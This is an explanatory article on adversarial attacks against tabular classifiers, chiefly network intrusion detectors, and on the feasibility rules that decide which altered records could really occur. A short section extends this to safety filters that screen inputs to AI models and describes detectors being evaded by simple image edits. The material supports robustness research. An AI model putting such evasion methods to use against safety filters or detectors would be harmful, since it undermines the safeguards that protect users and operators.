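# Feasibility Constraints on Adversarial Inputs: Tabular Data, Network Traffic and Safety Filters

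## Adversarial inputs and why tables differ from images

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered or chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail or malicious and benign network traffic. Most classifiers today learn to do this from labelled examples. When a classifier is used for security, attackers have a reason to look for inputs it gets wrong. Security researchers look for the same inputs to measure how well the classifier would withstand attacks.

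Some of the earliest examples of adversarial inputs date from 2004, when two groups of researchers showed that they existed for the linear classifiers in spam filters (US National Institute of Standards and Technology [NIST], 2025). Interest grew quickly after 2013, when researchers showed that small changes to a picture could change the label a deep neural network gave it. The usual definition of an adversarial input comes from that work on images. It fits badly when the input is a row in a table, such as a loan application or a summary of network traffic, because many of the altered rows a classifier gets wrong describe things that could never exist.

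### From an object to a decision

A classifier works on numbers, so an object must first be turned into a feature vector, an ordered list of numbers that each record one property, or feature, of the object. This is straightforward for a grey-scale image. A 28 by 28 pixel image becomes a list of 784 brightness values, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) scales to lie between 0 and 1. For a web page, somebody has to decide which properties to record. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) uses a phishing dataset whose features include the proportion of a page's links that are empty and the proportion that lead to other sites.

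The model then computes a score for each class from the vector, and the classifier returns the class with the highest score. With only two classes, the operator can instead set a threshold on a single score. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, compared four detectors of malicious traffic and set each threshold so that about 1% of benign traffic would raise an alarm. The vector is the model's only input, so two objects with identical vectors always receive the same decision.

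### The image convention

In the standard image experiment, the attacker may change each pixel independently, and the only restriction is on the total change, measured by a norm. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the common definition. Let x be the original vector, y its true label and f the classifier. An altered vector x′ is adversarial if f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖ is the norm and ε is a small limit that the experimenter chooses.

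The literature mostly uses three norms. If the original vector is (10, 20, 30) and the altered one is (13, 20, 26), the change is (3, 0, −4).

| Norm | What it measures | Value for (3, 0, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | How many entries changed | 2 |
| L2 | Straight-line distance: the square root of the summed squares | √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5 |
| L-infinity | The largest change to any one entry | 4 |

An L0 budget lets an attacker change a few pixels by any amount, while an L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel slightly. Carlini and Wagner made a well-known image classifier misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a difference no viewer could see.

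Besides hiding the change, the budget is meant to keep the correct label the same. If a person still sees the same cat, "cat" is still the right answer, and any other answer from the classifier is an error. The norm therefore stands in for human perception, but only roughly. Carlini and Wagner caution that no distance measures perceived similarity perfectly.

### How traffic becomes a table

An intrusion detector labels network traffic as benign or malicious. Older detectors compare traffic with signatures of known attacks, which gives few false alarms but misses uncatalogued attacks. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) describes the shift towards trained models, which need less expert rule-writing. Adversarial inputs threaten these trained detectors.

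Many of them work from flow records and never examine individual packets, the small units in which networks carry data. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), an internet standard, defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during a certain time and share common properties. Traditionally these are the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the transport protocol. A metering process captures the packet headers, timestamps them, calculates statistics and writes out one flow record, which becomes one row of a table. The traditional grouping covers one direction of a conversation, but the rows in Zaro's data combine both, with separate columns for what each side sent.

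Take an invented flow of five packets, of 100, 1,400, 1,400, 1,400 and 700 bytes, with gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 seconds between them. Part of its record would look like this:

| Feature | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Packets | 5 | Count |
| Total bytes | 5,000 | Sum of the sizes |
| Mean packet size | 1,000 | Total bytes ÷ packets |
| Duration (seconds) | 1.0 | Sum of the gaps |
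| Packets per second | 5 | Packets ÷ duration |
| Mean gap (seconds) | 0.25 | Average of the gaps |
| Longest gap (seconds) | 0.4 | Largest of the gaps |
| Protocol | TCP | Packet header |

Real records are much wider. After discarding addresses, ports, timestamps and columns that never vary, Zaro kept 82 numerical features per flow.

### Where the convention breaks down

The columns of such a table have different scales. Adding 100 bytes to the flow above is a change of only 2%, but it moves the raw vector by 100, while doubling the duration moves it by 1. An L-infinity budget of 50 would forbid the extra 100 bytes but allow the flow to last 50 seconds longer. Experimenters therefore rescale the features first. Ben-Tov and colleagues divide each change by the range of its feature, while Zaro works with standardised logarithms. Rescaling helps, but the same budget still permits larger relative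 changes in some features than in others. Zaro calculates that a budget of 0.2 lets a typical modifiable feature grow by a factor of about 1.9, and that for the middle half of those features the factor is between 1.4 and 2.8.

Models usually store a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, so switching from the second of three protocols to the first turns [0,1,0] into [1,0,0]. The L2 distance between any two categories is therefore √2, about 1.41. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that a much smaller numerical perturbation may produce the same misclassification, so the norm penalises the two kinds of change unevenly. Categories also have no intermediate values, so a yes-or-no feature set to 0.5 is meaningless, unlike a pixel set to half brightness.

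A change with a small norm can also change the right answer. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan application in which "employed" becomes "unemployed". Only one feature has changed, so the L0 norm of the change is 1, but the applicant is now a greater risk and a refusal may well be correct.

Attackers cannot control some features. A borrower, for example, cannot change a date of birth. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, cite round-trip times, which depend on the network as well as the sender. In Zaro's experiments, the simulated attacker could modify 42 of the 82 features. Zaro held the others fixed, including those that record the victim's replies.

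Many columns in a table depend on one another, which is the most awkward difference from images. Suppose an image-style attack lowers total bytes in the example from 5,000 to 4,500 but leaves the packet count and mean size alone. Five packets with a mean of 1,000 bytes add up to 5,000, so no set of packets could produce the altered row, even though the change is small by any sensible norm and each value is unremarkable by itself. Timing features also depend on one another. *NetDiffuser* (2026) notes that the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the gaps between packets are all calculated from the same intervals. Ben-Tov and colleagues illustrate the problem with an impossible phishing page, on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites.

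Finally, the norm limits used for images are tuned to human eyesight, so they have little meaning for data that people do not perceive, as Sheatsley and colleagues argue. Norms are still common in attacks on tabular models, probably because they suit methods borrowed from image research and no standard alternative exists. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of such attacks and found that 34 used a norm as an attack objective.

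### Threat models and success rates

Whether an altered row is possible depends partly on who alters it, so an experiment needs a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that claims about a defence cannot be tested properly without one. Anybody could refute the claim that a detector is robust by assuming an attacker with unlimited powers, and the detector's maker could defend the claim by ruling out whichever attack succeeded. A feasibility constraint is any condition that an adversarial input must meet to count as possible for the attacker in the threat model.

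An attacker usually wants an intrusion detector to label malicious traffic as benign. Attackers differ in how much they know about the detector. With white-box access, the attacker knows the whole system, including the model's architecture and training data, and can calculate which small change to each feature would do most to alter the decision. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it to test the worst case. With black-box access, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and may only be able to submit inputs and observe the resulting labels or scores. Even so, NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a substitute model, attack that, and try the results on the real target. Grey-box access falls between the two, as when an attacker knows which features a detector uses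 but not how it weighs them. Of the 61 tabular attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues catalogued, 32 were black-box, 23 white-box and 6 grey-box.

Experiments usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs that the classifier gets wrong. In tables this figure can mislead, because it includes inputs that could not occur. The feasible success rate counts only those that are both misclassified and compliant with the constraints. Ben-Tov and colleagues divide both counts by the same total:

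- attack success rate = misclassified inputs ÷ attempted inputs
- feasible success rate = inputs both misclassified and compliant ÷ attempted inputs

Suppose a researcher alters 100 malicious flow records. The detector labels 80 of them benign, and 20 of those 80 also satisfy every constraint. The attack success rate is 80% and the feasible success rate is 20%. The other 60 successes violate at least one constraint, so they could not occur as real traffic. The share of successes that are feasible is a separate figure, 20 out of 80, or 25%.

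The lower figure needs care too, because "possible" here means only that the input broke none of the rules on the researcher's list, which may be incomplete or wrong. Even with a perfect list, 20% is only what this particular attack achieved. If the attack ignored the rules while searching and the researcher checked them only afterwards, an attack that respected the rules from the start might succeed more often. Comparing experiments is harder still, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, warns against directly comparing success rates obtained under different threat models.

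### Safety filters and the question of what counts

A safety filter is a classifier that blocks harmful text, images or requests before or after an AI model handles them. For example, it might check a user's message before a chatbot answers it, or a picture that an image generator has just produced. NIST observes that as developers add technical protections against misuse, attacks on those protections have become another high-stakes problem. Like an intrusion detector, a safety filter faces attackers who want harmful inputs to be labelled "harmless". But testers cannot simply adopt the rules used for images or tables, because a written message has no pixels to brighten slightly and no column of totals that must agree with the other columns.

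Feasibility rules that are too loose count failures on inputs that nobody could send, while overly strict ones leave out what attackers really do. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector that analysed images of web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial inputs, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of mathematical optimisation. Cropping can alter a large part of an image, so a test limited to tiny changes in pixel values could miss it.

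Some researchers now state whether their results concern feasible traffic or only altered features. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri et al. (2026) changed traffic features without enforcing protocol rules. They treat their successful attacks as evidence of a weakness in the model, and don't claim that every altered row corresponds to traffic someone could generate. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) likewise calls its procedure a stress test on features. Such results tell us about the model, but they leave open how worried the operator of a real network should be.

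Researchers have proposed several conditions that a test input must meet before a failure on it counts against the classifier. The input should be valid, meaning that it breaks no rule on types, ranges or relations between features; it should correspond to a real object; the attacker should be able to produce it; it should still serve the attacker's purpose; and it should look plausible to a person who inspects it. Researchers do not agree on the full list. Five of the studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed acknowledge plausibility as an established requirement but dispute how strictly it should apply outside images.

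## Which records are possible: types, ranges and dependencies

Validity concerns only the numbers in a record, so a researcher can check a record against a stated list of rules without sending or capturing packets. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) defines each rule as a yes-or-no test on the model's input vector. It treats separately whether the vector resembles real data and whether anyone could reconstruct network events that would produce it.

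### The kinds of rule

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) sorts the rules for tabular data into four kinds: the type of each feature, its upper and lower bounds, whether the attacker can modify it, and its relations with other features. In network data, these relations are either arithmetic or between categories that exclude one another.

A type rule limits a column to one type of value. Packet counts must be whole numbers, so a flow can't have 12.6 packets, but a duration can be fractional. The columns that encode a protocol must contain exactly one 1, since [1,1,0] would make the flow both TCP and UDP. Attacks borrowed from image research often change every entry by a small fraction, which breaks these rules. Rounding afterwards restores the type but can cancel the attack, since a count changed from 10 to 10.3 rounds back to 10.

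Range rules set a feature's lowest and highest values. Some follow from what the feature means. No flow has a negative duration, and Sheatsley and colleagues require TCP ports to lie between 1 and 65,535. Others reflect how networks carry data, such as the 1,500-byte cap on TCP and UDP packets in *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019). Many ranges, however, are the lowest and highest values in a dataset. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, find these for each type of attack and move any value outside them back to the nearest limit. Such a range is a weaker guide to what is possible, because a flow can last longer than any in the dataset.

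Checking whether an attacker changed only permitted features requires both the original record and the altered one. Suppose the original shows 14 packets sent by the victim and the altered version shows 11. A count of 11 is possible, but the change breaks the rule if the threat model holds the victim's replies fixed. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore separate limits on the domain from limits on the adversary. Traffic that violates TCP/IP, the family of protocols used on the internet, is impermissible whoever sends it, whereas a list of immutable features applies only to a particular attacker. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) count 324 such features among the 756 in a version of CTU-13, a dataset of botnet and ordinary traffic from a Czech university.

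A category in one column can rule out values in other columns. For example, TCP packets carry flags, which are single-bit markers that open, acknowledge and close a connection. UDP has no such flags, so a UDP flow cannot contain SYN, the flag that opens a TCP connection. Some services also require a particular protocol. In the data that Sheatsley and colleagues used, the file-transfer service FTP runs over TCP, while another, TFTP, runs over UDP.

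Arithmetic relations can be inequalities or equations. The smallest packet size cannot exceed the mean, the mean cannot exceed the largest packet size, and the mean must equal total bytes divided by the number of packets. Some equations link a whole group of columns. In a classifier of malicious web domains, Chernikova and Oprea require the shares of connections with different kinds of content to add up to 1. Their example of such a rule has four features with values 0.20, 0.13, 0.33 and 0.34. Changing the first to 0.50 and the last to 0.40 makes the sum 1.36, although every value still lies between 0 and 1.

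A single dataset can have hundreds of these relations. For CTU-13, Simonetto and colleagues found 360, of which 326 are linear, meaning that they only add features or multiply them by constants. They found only 10 in a dataset of loan applications, but one of these is nonlinear and requires the instalment I to equal L × R(1+R)^T ÷ ((1+R)^T − 1), where L is the loan amount, R the interest rate and T the term. Changing the term alone therefore makes the application invalid.

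### Checking one record

For example, a flow might contain 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, last 2 seconds, and have a smallest packet of 400 bytes. Its mean packet size is 5,000 ÷ 10 = 500 bytes, and its rate is 10 ÷ 2 = 5 packets per second. An attack raises the packet count to 20 and leaves every other column unchanged.

The new count is a whole number within any sensible range, and the smallest packet is still below the recorded mean, so the record passes tests of type, range and order. But its values are inconsistent with each other. Twenty packets totalling 5,000 bytes have a mean of 250 bytes, but the recorded mean is 500. Twenty packets in 2 seconds make a rate of 10 per second, but the recorded rate is 5. Correcting the mean and the rate would still leave a contradiction, because 20 packets of at least 400 bytes need at least 8,000 bytes, and the record has only 5,000.

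Recalculating the mean and the rate still leaves the record impossible, because the corrected mean of 250 is below the smallest packet size. The attacker has to add bytes or make some packets smaller. Sending ten extra 400-byte packets within the same 2 seconds would give 20 packets, 9,000 bytes, a mean of 450 and a rate of 10. That record satisfies all the rules above, but four columns have changed instead of one. Sheatsley and colleagues include the extra changes when they measure the distance between the original and altered records, so these changes use up some of the attacker's budget.

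### Keeping related features in step

Zhang and colleagues describe three ways for an attack to satisfy feasibility constraints while it searches. A mask stops the search from changing certain features, clipping brings values back into range, and equations replace a dependent feature's value with one computed from the features it depends on. It is harder to decide which features the attack should change directly and which it should compute from them.

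Sheatsley and colleagues let the transport protocol lead. They call a feature primary if setting it to a particular value limits the values that other features can take, and secondary if it imposes no limits of this kind. In their network data the protocols are primary, while services and flags are secondary. Each rule has the form

x_k ⇒ (x₁ ∈ Y₁) ∧ (x₂ ∈ Y₂) ∧ … ∧ (xₙ ∈ Yₙ)

If the record has primary feature k, feature 1 must take a value from the set Y₁, feature 2 from the set Y₂, and so on. The researchers infer these sets from training data.

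When the attack proposes a change, the method looks up which protocols permit it. If the current protocol permits the change, the record keeps that protocol. If only one other protocol does, the method switches the record to that protocol and zeroes every feature the new protocol does not allow. In one example, the attack changes the service of a UDP flow from TFTP to FTP, so the protocol becomes TCP and all non-TCP features become zero. If several other protocols permit the change, the method picks the one that the attack scores as most useful.

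The number of features an attack can change depends heavily on the protocol. Sheatsley and colleagues used NSL-KDD, an older benchmark of labelled connections, which has 123 features once the categories are encoded. Of these, 112 can vary for TCP connections, but only 27 for UDP and 29 for ICMP, which carries error and diagnostic messages.

Rules of this form catch a flag on the wrong protocol, but they cannot express a sum or a ratio because they give each feature its own set of permitted values. The worked record would still pass with its count changed to 20, because 20 packets, 5,000 bytes and a mean size of 500 are each permitted for a TCP flow.

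FENCE, the method of Chernikova and Oprea, also handles arithmetic dependencies between features. Engineers build these features by taking a minimum, maximum, average or total over raw records, so a vector is feasible only if some set of raw records would yield all its values. Features that must change together form a family, and each family has a representative that changes first. At each step, FENCE finds the feature that most influences the attacker's objective. If that feature belongs to no family, FENCE changes it alone. Otherwise, it changes the family's representative, recalculates the other members and measures the distance from the original record. If the distance is too large, it halves the change and tries again.

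The method can keep a mean consistent by changing the total, leaving the count fixed and dividing the total by the count. When the attacker adds an event of size v, the minimum becomes the smaller of the old minimum and v, the maximum becomes the larger of the old maximum and v, and the mean becomes the new total divided by the new count. Adding the ten extra 400-byte packets above leaves the minimum at 400 and brings the mean to 450.

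In CTU-13, each family consists of the columns for one port, the number that identifies a service on a host. Chernikova and Oprea summarise each minute of traffic by port and use packets sent as the representative of each family. The 1,500-byte cap ties bytes to packets, and another rule ties duration to packets because the monitoring software closes connections that stay idle for too long. One connection that the method added has 87 packets, 112,404 bytes and a duration of 432 seconds. That is exactly 1,292 bytes per packet and an average gap of about five seconds between packets, so the columns are consistent with one another.

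Someone must define the families, their representatives and their updates for each new application, although the update functions are reusable. Chernikova and Oprea state that FENCE guarantees feasible vectors, but the guarantee holds only if the families are complete, because no function maintains a dependency that nobody noticed.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, use a simpler scheme for CICIDS2018, another benchmark of labelled traffic. They divide its 76 input features into three groups:

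| Group | Features | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| Modified | Forward packets, backward packets, forward bytes, backward bytes, duration | The attack changes them within their valid ranges |
| Related | Forward, backward and total packets per second; bytes per second; mean packet size overall, forward and backward; ratio of backward to forward packets | Formulas recalculate them from the modified features |
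| Unmodified | The other 63 | They keep their original values |

The dataset came without explicit formulas, so Zhang and colleagues worked out and checked the eight relations themselves. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adopted the same division in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*. Both papers let the attacker change the backward packets and bytes, which Zaro holds fixed, so researchers disagree even on which columns an attacker can modify.

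The scheme maintains only those eight relations. CICFlowMeter, the tool that produced the dataset's columns, also records the smallest packet sizes and the gaps between packets, which the scheme leaves unchanged. If the scheme were applied to the worked record, the mean would change to 250 and the rate to 10 to match the new count, but the smallest packet would remain at 400, impossibly larger than the mean. Changing the duration causes a similar problem, because the average gap between packets no longer matches it.

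*NetDiffuser* measures correlations instead of writing rules. It groups columns that vary together closely and lets the attack change only columns it considers relatively independent. These include the smallest packet size, which is only weakly correlated with the mean packet size, although the paper acknowledges that changing one can affect the other. Correlation is a poor substitute for a rule here because two columns can be weakly correlated across a dataset and still be connected by a hard limit. If the worked record's smallest packet rises to 600 bytes while its mean stays at 500, the flow is impossible.

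### Turning rules into penalties

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues separate the rules from the attack. The user writes the rules in a small formal language, and the software translates them into a form that different attacks can use. The language has this grammar, in which a vertical bar separates alternatives:

ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ⪰ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

A numerical expression ψ can be a constant c, a feature f, the original value xᵢ of a feature, or two expressions joined by ⊕ (addition, subtraction, multiplication or division). A rule ω either compares two expressions using ⪰ (any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >) or requires a feature to take one of several listed values. The user can combine rules with "and" (∧) or "or" (∨).

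Rules can refer to original values, so the language can express limits on the attacker as well as on the domain. For example, the rule "packets ≥ original packets" describes an attacker who can add packets but not remove them, as Chernikova and Oprea assume.

The software turns each rule into a penalty, a number that is zero if the record obeys the rule and grows as the record moves away from obeying it:

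| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| ψ₁ = ψ₂ | The absolute difference between ψ₁ and ψ₂ |
| ψ₁ ≤ ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂) |
| ψ₁ < ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂ + τ), where τ is a tiny positive number |
| A value from a list | The distance to the nearest value on the list |
| ω₁ and ω₂ | The sum of the two penalties |
| ω₁ or ω₂ | The smaller of the two penalties |

Conditional rules can be written with "or". For example, the rule that only TCP flows have SYN flags becomes "the TCP column equals 1, or the SYN count equals 0". A UDP flow with one SYN flag has a 0 in the TCP column and a SYN count of 1, so it misses each condition by 1 and the penalty is min(1, 1) = 1. A TCP flow meets the first condition, so its penalty is 0 however many SYN flags it has.

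The example record needs four rules. The columns of the next table give the penalties for the original record and three altered versions: one with only the count changed, one with the mean and rate recalculated as well, and one with ten extra packets of 400 bytes.

| Rule | Original | Count changed | Mean and rate recalculated | Ten packets added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean = bytes ÷ packets | 0 | 500 − 250 = 250 | 0 | 0 |
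| Rate = packets ÷ duration | 0 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Packets × smallest ≤ bytes | 0 | 8,000 − 5,000 = 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Smallest ≤ mean | 0 | 0 | 400 − 250 = 150 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 3,255 | 3,150 | 0 |

Only the original and the version with ten added packets are valid. The size of a non-zero total is harder to interpret because it depends on units. For example, the recorded rate is half what it should be, yet it contributes only 5 to the total of 3,255. The total also depends on how the user writes the rules. Writing the rule about the mean as "bytes = packets × mean" keeps its meaning but raises the penalty for the changed count from 250 to 10,000 − 5,000 = 5,000.

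Simonetto and colleagues scale every feature to between 0 and 1, which reduces the effect of units. *A Unified Framework* gives the penalties equal weight, while *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) adds adjustable multipliers so that users can enforce some rules more strictly than others. Neither the scaling nor the weighting changes which records count as valid, because a record is valid exactly when its total penalty is zero.

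A graded penalty helps an attack because it shows whether a change has brought the record closer to obeying the rules. Simonetto and colleagues built two attacks on this idea. One subtracts the penalties from the quantity it maximises. The other is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates candidate records, keeps the best, and counts a candidate as successful only if its total penalty is zero. They had first tried ignoring the rules during the search and repairing the results afterwards with a mathematical solver, but either the repaired records no longer fooled the classifier or the solver could not find a repair within the permitted distance.

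### How often altered records break the rules

*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of the records that standard attacks produce are invalid. The researchers trained a neural network with three hidden layers on NSL-KDD, ran seven well-known attacks on the malicious records and passed the results through a filter. Up to 80.3% of the adversarial records were invalid, depending on the attack.

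The Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for a minimal change, had the lowest share of invalid records. Grini and colleagues judged FGSM, BIM and PGD, which tend to modify every column, to be less suitable for network data. The results also depended on the model used to generate the records. With a convolutional network, a design best known from image recognition, those three attacks and DeepFool produced no valid records.

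The rules behind the 80.3% are fairly narrow, so a stricter filter might reject more records. The printed filter, which covers TCP flows, converts yes-or-no columns to whole numbers and requires them to be 0 or 1. It also requires the UDP and ICMP columns to be 0 and checks for a service and a flag that TCP allows. It tests no arithmetic relation between columns, although the paper discusses durations, byte counts and packet counts as examples of numerical dependencies. It would also accept a record with two TCP services switched on, which the paper's rule forbids.

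Another detail could instead have raised the figure. The text describes rounding to the nearest whole number, but the printed filter "casts" values to integers, which drops the fraction in many programming languages. If it does so here, a TCP column changed from 1 to 0.97 would become 0, and the filter would reject a record that would have passed with rounding. The 80.3% figure is good evidence that unconstrained attacks can produce mostly invalid records, but it comes from one dataset and a filter this sensitive to implementation, so it is not a general rate for network traffic.

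Zaro did test arithmetic, in November 2026 experiments on a corrected version of the CIC-IDS2017 benchmark. After each change, the procedure clipped values to the range of the training data, rounded whole-number features and put every minimum, mean and maximum in the right order. Those steps do not guarantee identities, the equations between columns that must always hold. Zaro also measured how often the altered flows broke them, and repeated the experiment with the identities enforced. The worked record, with its count changed to 20, passes the simple tests but breaks the equations.

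### What a valid record leaves open

Even a sensible list of rules can miss a contradiction. Suppose the original worked record has another column, for the largest packet, with a value of 1,400 bytes. The record is possible, but only if one packet has 1,400 bytes and the other nine have 400 each, since 1,400 + 9 × 400 = 5,000. If only the largest packet changes, to 1,500 bytes, the flow cannot exist, because one packet of 1,500 bytes and nine of at least 400 total at least 5,100 bytes. Yet all four penalties remain zero, the mean still lies between the smallest and largest packets, and 1,500 is within the cap. A fifth rule, that the largest packet plus (packets − 1) × the smallest cannot exceed total bytes, would catch this. A column for the standard deviation of packet sizes would require more rules.

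Even a complete list of constraints would let us check only whether the numbers can occur together, not whether an attacker can produce packets with them. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* recalculates derived totals after each change, but does not claim that editing a packet trace could yield every resulting vector. A valid record can also be far from anything in the training data, such as a flow that stays open for a month, or may no longer describe a working attack. When Sheatsley and colleagues' method turns a UDP flow into a TCP flow, the new record obeys their protocol rules, but the original attack may have worked only over UDP.

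## Where the rules come from and how accurate they are

The missing rule about the largest packet is easy to add once somebody notices it, but missing rules are hard to notice because datasets rarely come with a full list. To find the rules, researchers can ask experts, run an algorithm that mines them from the data, or train a generative model to imitate the data and hope that it learns them.

Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 28 enforced relations between features. Nineteen used explicit rules, which researchers wrote by hand in 14 studies and extracted automatically in five (one of those five also used manual inspection). Thirteen enforced the relations implicitly, mostly through generative models. These counts add up to more than 28, so a few studies must have done both.

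### Rules from experts

An expert can usually say why a rule holds, but it is hard to list every rule. UDP has no TCP flags because of how the protocols are defined, and a mean equals a total divided by a count because the software calculates it that way. *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2025) traces the rules in network data to protocols, to general principles (queues build up before packets are dropped) and to choices made in a particular network, such as where the operator measures traffic. Standards documents typically describe one protocol at a time, so they omit relations that come from interactions between protocols or from the layout of one network.

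Hand-written lists therefore tend to be short. Hè and colleagues give the example of Zoom2Net, which reconstructs detailed network measurements from coarse ones and uses a small set of manual rules. It occasionally estimated that fewer bytes had arrived in an interval than had been retransmitted in it, which is impossible.

### Rules left to a generative model

A generative model trains on real rows to produce new rows that resemble them. If it learned exactly how the columns vary together, it would never produce an impossible row, and nobody would need to write rules. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, tested how close such models come to this. They trained five models on each of six datasets and counted the generated rows that broke at least one known rule. Each dataset had between 4 and 31 rules, all linear inequalities, such as "the highest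 haemoglobin level is at least the lowest".

| Dataset | Lowest violation rate among the five models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| URL (web addresses) | 3.0% | 11.1% |
| WiDS (intensive-care patients) | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| LCLD (loans) | 3.9% | 100.0% |
| Heloc (home-equity credit) | 41.6% | 57.0% |
| FSP (faulty steel plates) | 63.7% | 74.3% |
| News (online articles) | 44.8% | 72.6% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues summarise this result by saying that up to 99% of samples violated constraints. That figure describes the worst cases, and the same kinds of model did fairly well on web addresses. Still, more than half the rows were invalid in 16 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

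The rates get so high partly because a single broken rule makes the whole row invalid. If a model broke each of 31 rules in 5% of rows, and the violations were independent, about 80% of rows would break at least one (1 − 0.95³¹ ≈ 0.80). The rates are probably also high because real records are often exactly at the limit of what a rule allows. A patient with one haemoglobin test has the same highest and lowest level, so a tiny error in either column can put the lowest above the highest.

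Nobody had altered these synthetic rows to fool a classifier, so the percentages are not failure rates for attacks. But they do show that a model can imitate a table quite well and still break the table's rules. Generators of network traffic have the same problem. Hè and colleagues report that NetShare, a leading generator, produces UDP packets with TCP flags. Another generator, NetDiffusion, tries to correct its output but keeps the invalid version if a few attempts fail.

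Stoian and colleagues eliminated rule violations for every model on their six datasets by adding a layer that repairs each row. The layer takes the features in a fixed order, uses the rules to work out the lowest and highest value each may have given those already set, and moves any value outside that range to the nearest permitted one. Someone has to write the rules as inequalities first. The researchers took them from dataset descriptions or their own expertise, and used only datasets with at least three known rules. Because the layer enforces only the rules it is given, the quality of its repairs depends on those rules being correct and complete.

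### Soundness and completeness

A list of rules is sound if it accepts no impossible records, and complete if it accepts every possible record. If P is the set of possible records and A is the set the list accepts, soundness means A ⊆ P and completeness means P ⊆ A.

Either property is easy to achieve alone, but the resulting list of rules can be useless in an experiment. An empty list is complete because it accepts everything. A list that contains both "the flow is UDP" and "the flow is not UDP" is sound because it rejects everything.

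An unsound list of rules makes a classifier look weaker than it is in a robustness test, because the test counts successful attacks that could not happen in practice. An incomplete list makes the classifier look stronger than it is, because the test leaves out some successful attacks that could happen.

Nobody can list every possible record, so researchers have to estimate both completeness and soundness. To estimate completeness, they apply the rules to real records that were not used to create them and count how many pass. Soundness is harder to estimate because it requires examples of impossible records, which ordinary datasets do not contain.

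### Valiant's algorithm

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant described a way to learn rules from valid examples alone. It starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each rule that an observation breaks. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) applied this method to adversarial inputs in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*.

Each rule is a clause, a set of statements joined by "or", and a record satisfies it if at least one statement is true. With two yes/no features, "UDP" and "has a TCP flag", there are four clauses that mention both. Suppose the algorithm sees a TCP flow with a flag, then a UDP flow without one, and later an ICMP flow, which has no TCP flags either.

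| Clause | Meaning | Flagged TCP flow | UDP flow | ICMP flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDP or flag | Every non-UDP flow has a TCP flag | Kept | Kept | Deleted |
| UDP or no flag | Every flow with a TCP flag is UDP | Deleted | | |
| Not UDP or flag | Every UDP flow has a TCP flag | Kept | Deleted | |
| Not UDP or no flag | No UDP flow has a TCP flag | Kept | Kept | Kept |

After the first two flows, two clauses remain. "No UDP flow has a TCP flag" is true, while "Every non-UDP flow has a TCP flag" is false, but neither flow contradicts it. The list is now sound because it accepts only the two combinations the algorithm has processed, but it is incomplete because it would reject every ICMP flow. When the algorithm processes the ICMP flow, it deletes the false clause, and the list is then both sound and complete for these two features.

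Bad data cause the opposite problem. If a fault in the recording software produced one UDP flow with a TCP flag, the algorithm would permanently delete the true clause that UDP flows have no TCP flags.

Real features have more than two values, so Sheatsley and colleagues let a clause name a set of values for each feature. If these sets are too large, the finished list of clauses can memorise the training data. Suppose a table has only two columns, protocol and service, and each set contains every value but one. A typical clause is then "the protocol is not UDP, or the service is not FTP", which only a UDP flow with FTP can break. Each combination missing from the data has a clause like this, and no observation deletes it, so the list accepts only the training records.

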